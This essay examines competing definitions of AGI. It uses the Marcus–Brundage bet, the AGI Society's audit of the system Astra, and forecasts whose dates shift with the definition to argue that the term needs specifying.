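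Forrester is right that the threshold is very high. A system that did everything in the first two rows would score six, short of the eight it needs. It would also have to do two of the four tasks at the limits of human ability, which hardly any person could manage. Marcus and Brundage say they drew on two earlier essays, which proposed criteria for AGI and for matching leading humans, so the bet combines two different bars. It can show that AGI has arrived, but a system could fail it and still match an ordinary adult at every task on the list that ordinary adults can do.

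Marcus had also asked for less in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether a machine could do at least three of five tasks by 2029. Four of those tasks are in the 2024 list, but he and Brundage left out the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they excluded physical tasks. He therefore raised the bar for cognitive tasks while dropping the physical one. This is the best evidence I know of that a sceptic raised the bar, although he did so openly and nearly two years before Astra.

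In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, in a comment quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. That was already a strict reading, and some of the tasks look closer now. Astra learns small, unfamiliar games on coloured grids in a few minutes, but the task covers "almost any new video game". AI systems have written many computer-checked proofs, but the proof task requires them to translate other people's proofs, and a proposed clarification asks for 20 successes out of 20. The Riemann proof might impress the judges as a discovery, but Alpöge guided the search, and the discovery task allows little or no human involvement.

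### The AGI Society's audit

The AGI Society, which runs the conference series that began in 2008, responded to Brockman and Huang on 10 September. It noted that neither had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. Its table shows what each test evaluates and what is known about Astra.

The older proposals include the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the robot student test, in which a machine must earn a degree. The society also included more recent benchmarks and the ten tasks from Marcus's bet. For the first two entries, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the table has only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. This is reasonable for the imitation game, because a newer model can probably converse at least as well as an older one. The Lovelace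 Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Developers can seldom explain a particular LLM output in that way, so this test may now be too easy to be useful.

The audit found evidence about Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. According to the audit, nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. None of the evaluated areas involves a body or several years of study, so results in them can't replace testing whether Astra can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or finish a degree.

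The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI than about OpenAI's research.

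According to the audit, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of what "general" means. An audit like this can show which claims lack evidence, but it can't settle whether a machine has reached AGI, because nobody has agreed how many of the tests a machine must pass or which ones matter most.

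### What a definition does to a forecast

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The Metaculus figures here are from 26 July.

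| Forecast | What the system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a text-based Turing test; get 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths; explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners; assemble a model car from its instructions; do well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems | October 2032 |
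| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are easier to compare because they come from the same site and similar numbers of forecasters. Changing the definition moves the date by about four years. The gap between 2028 and 2050 also reflects differences between the two groups of people, so the difference in definitions can't explain all 22 years, but it must explain a lot of the gap. The word "every" makes the definition very demanding, because a machine that outperformed the best tenth of professionals in all but one occupation would still not count.

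The earliest date also depends on more than ability, since a system could have the abilities long before the "weakly general" question resolves. LLMs have been good at school maths and ambiguous pronouns for years, but the question requires one system to do everything on the list and limits how many SAT papers its training data may contain. Most LLMs have probably been trained on far more than that. Somebody also has to run the tests before the question can resolve.

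The 2050 date sounds more confident than it is. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only for that case. Somebody who held both of these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The question depends on whether the panel will agree, so forecasters are also partly predicting how people will use the word. All three forecasts were made before Astra's release.

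### Replacing the word

If the bar depends this much on the definition, one option is to give up the term. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general, proposed aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which means learning to beat people at anything important that they do. Their term usefully makes adaptation an explicit requirement. But "important" is at least as vague as "economically valuable", and "superhuman" raises the bar. Novice, the invented fast learner, would not qualify if it stopped improving at a human level.

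*The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January 2026, keeps the term but argues that it is incomplete. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. It argues that every notion of AGI depends on the distribution of tasks, and that even a small change in the distribution can disqualify a system.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of tasks that fit in one session and 40% of those that require it to remember things for weeks. The standard is 90% overall. If 5% of tasks are of the long kind, it scores

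0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 92.25%,

and passes. If 15% are, it scores 86.75% and fails. Two people could agree on the 90% standard and disagree about the verdict, and each might accuse the other of moving the bar, when they had only pictured different kinds of work.

This doesn't make the choice of tasks arbitrary. For example, someone could require 90% on each kind of task, and the system would then fail regardless of the mixture. But someone who says a machine "is AGI" needs to say which tasks they mean, just as someone who says a car is "fast enough" needs to say for what.

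*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and asks researchers to stop organising their work around AGI. Besides the illusion of consensus, it warns of "generality debt", which builds up when people put off deciding what a system is for because a general one will supposedly handle everything. It recommends specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. For example, a hospital that wants fewer medication errors can define and measure success without knowing whether the software is AGI.

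A vague term can be useful while the thing it names is far away. In 2002, "AGI" was enough to distinguish Voss and Goertzel's ambitions from chess programs and medical expert systems. No machine came near any of the three definitions, so it hardly mattered which one they meant. But people do need to choose a definition before machines can meet one without meeting the others.

Brockman told Stratechery that he and his colleagues had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". One would expect this if the definitions were easy to confuse when machines were far from meeting any of them, and have become easier to tell apart as machines improve. A laboratory that wants its machines to do more paid work now has reason to build something different from one that wants to match a person's ability to learn, and the term "AGI" doesn't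 indicate how close either is to its goal.
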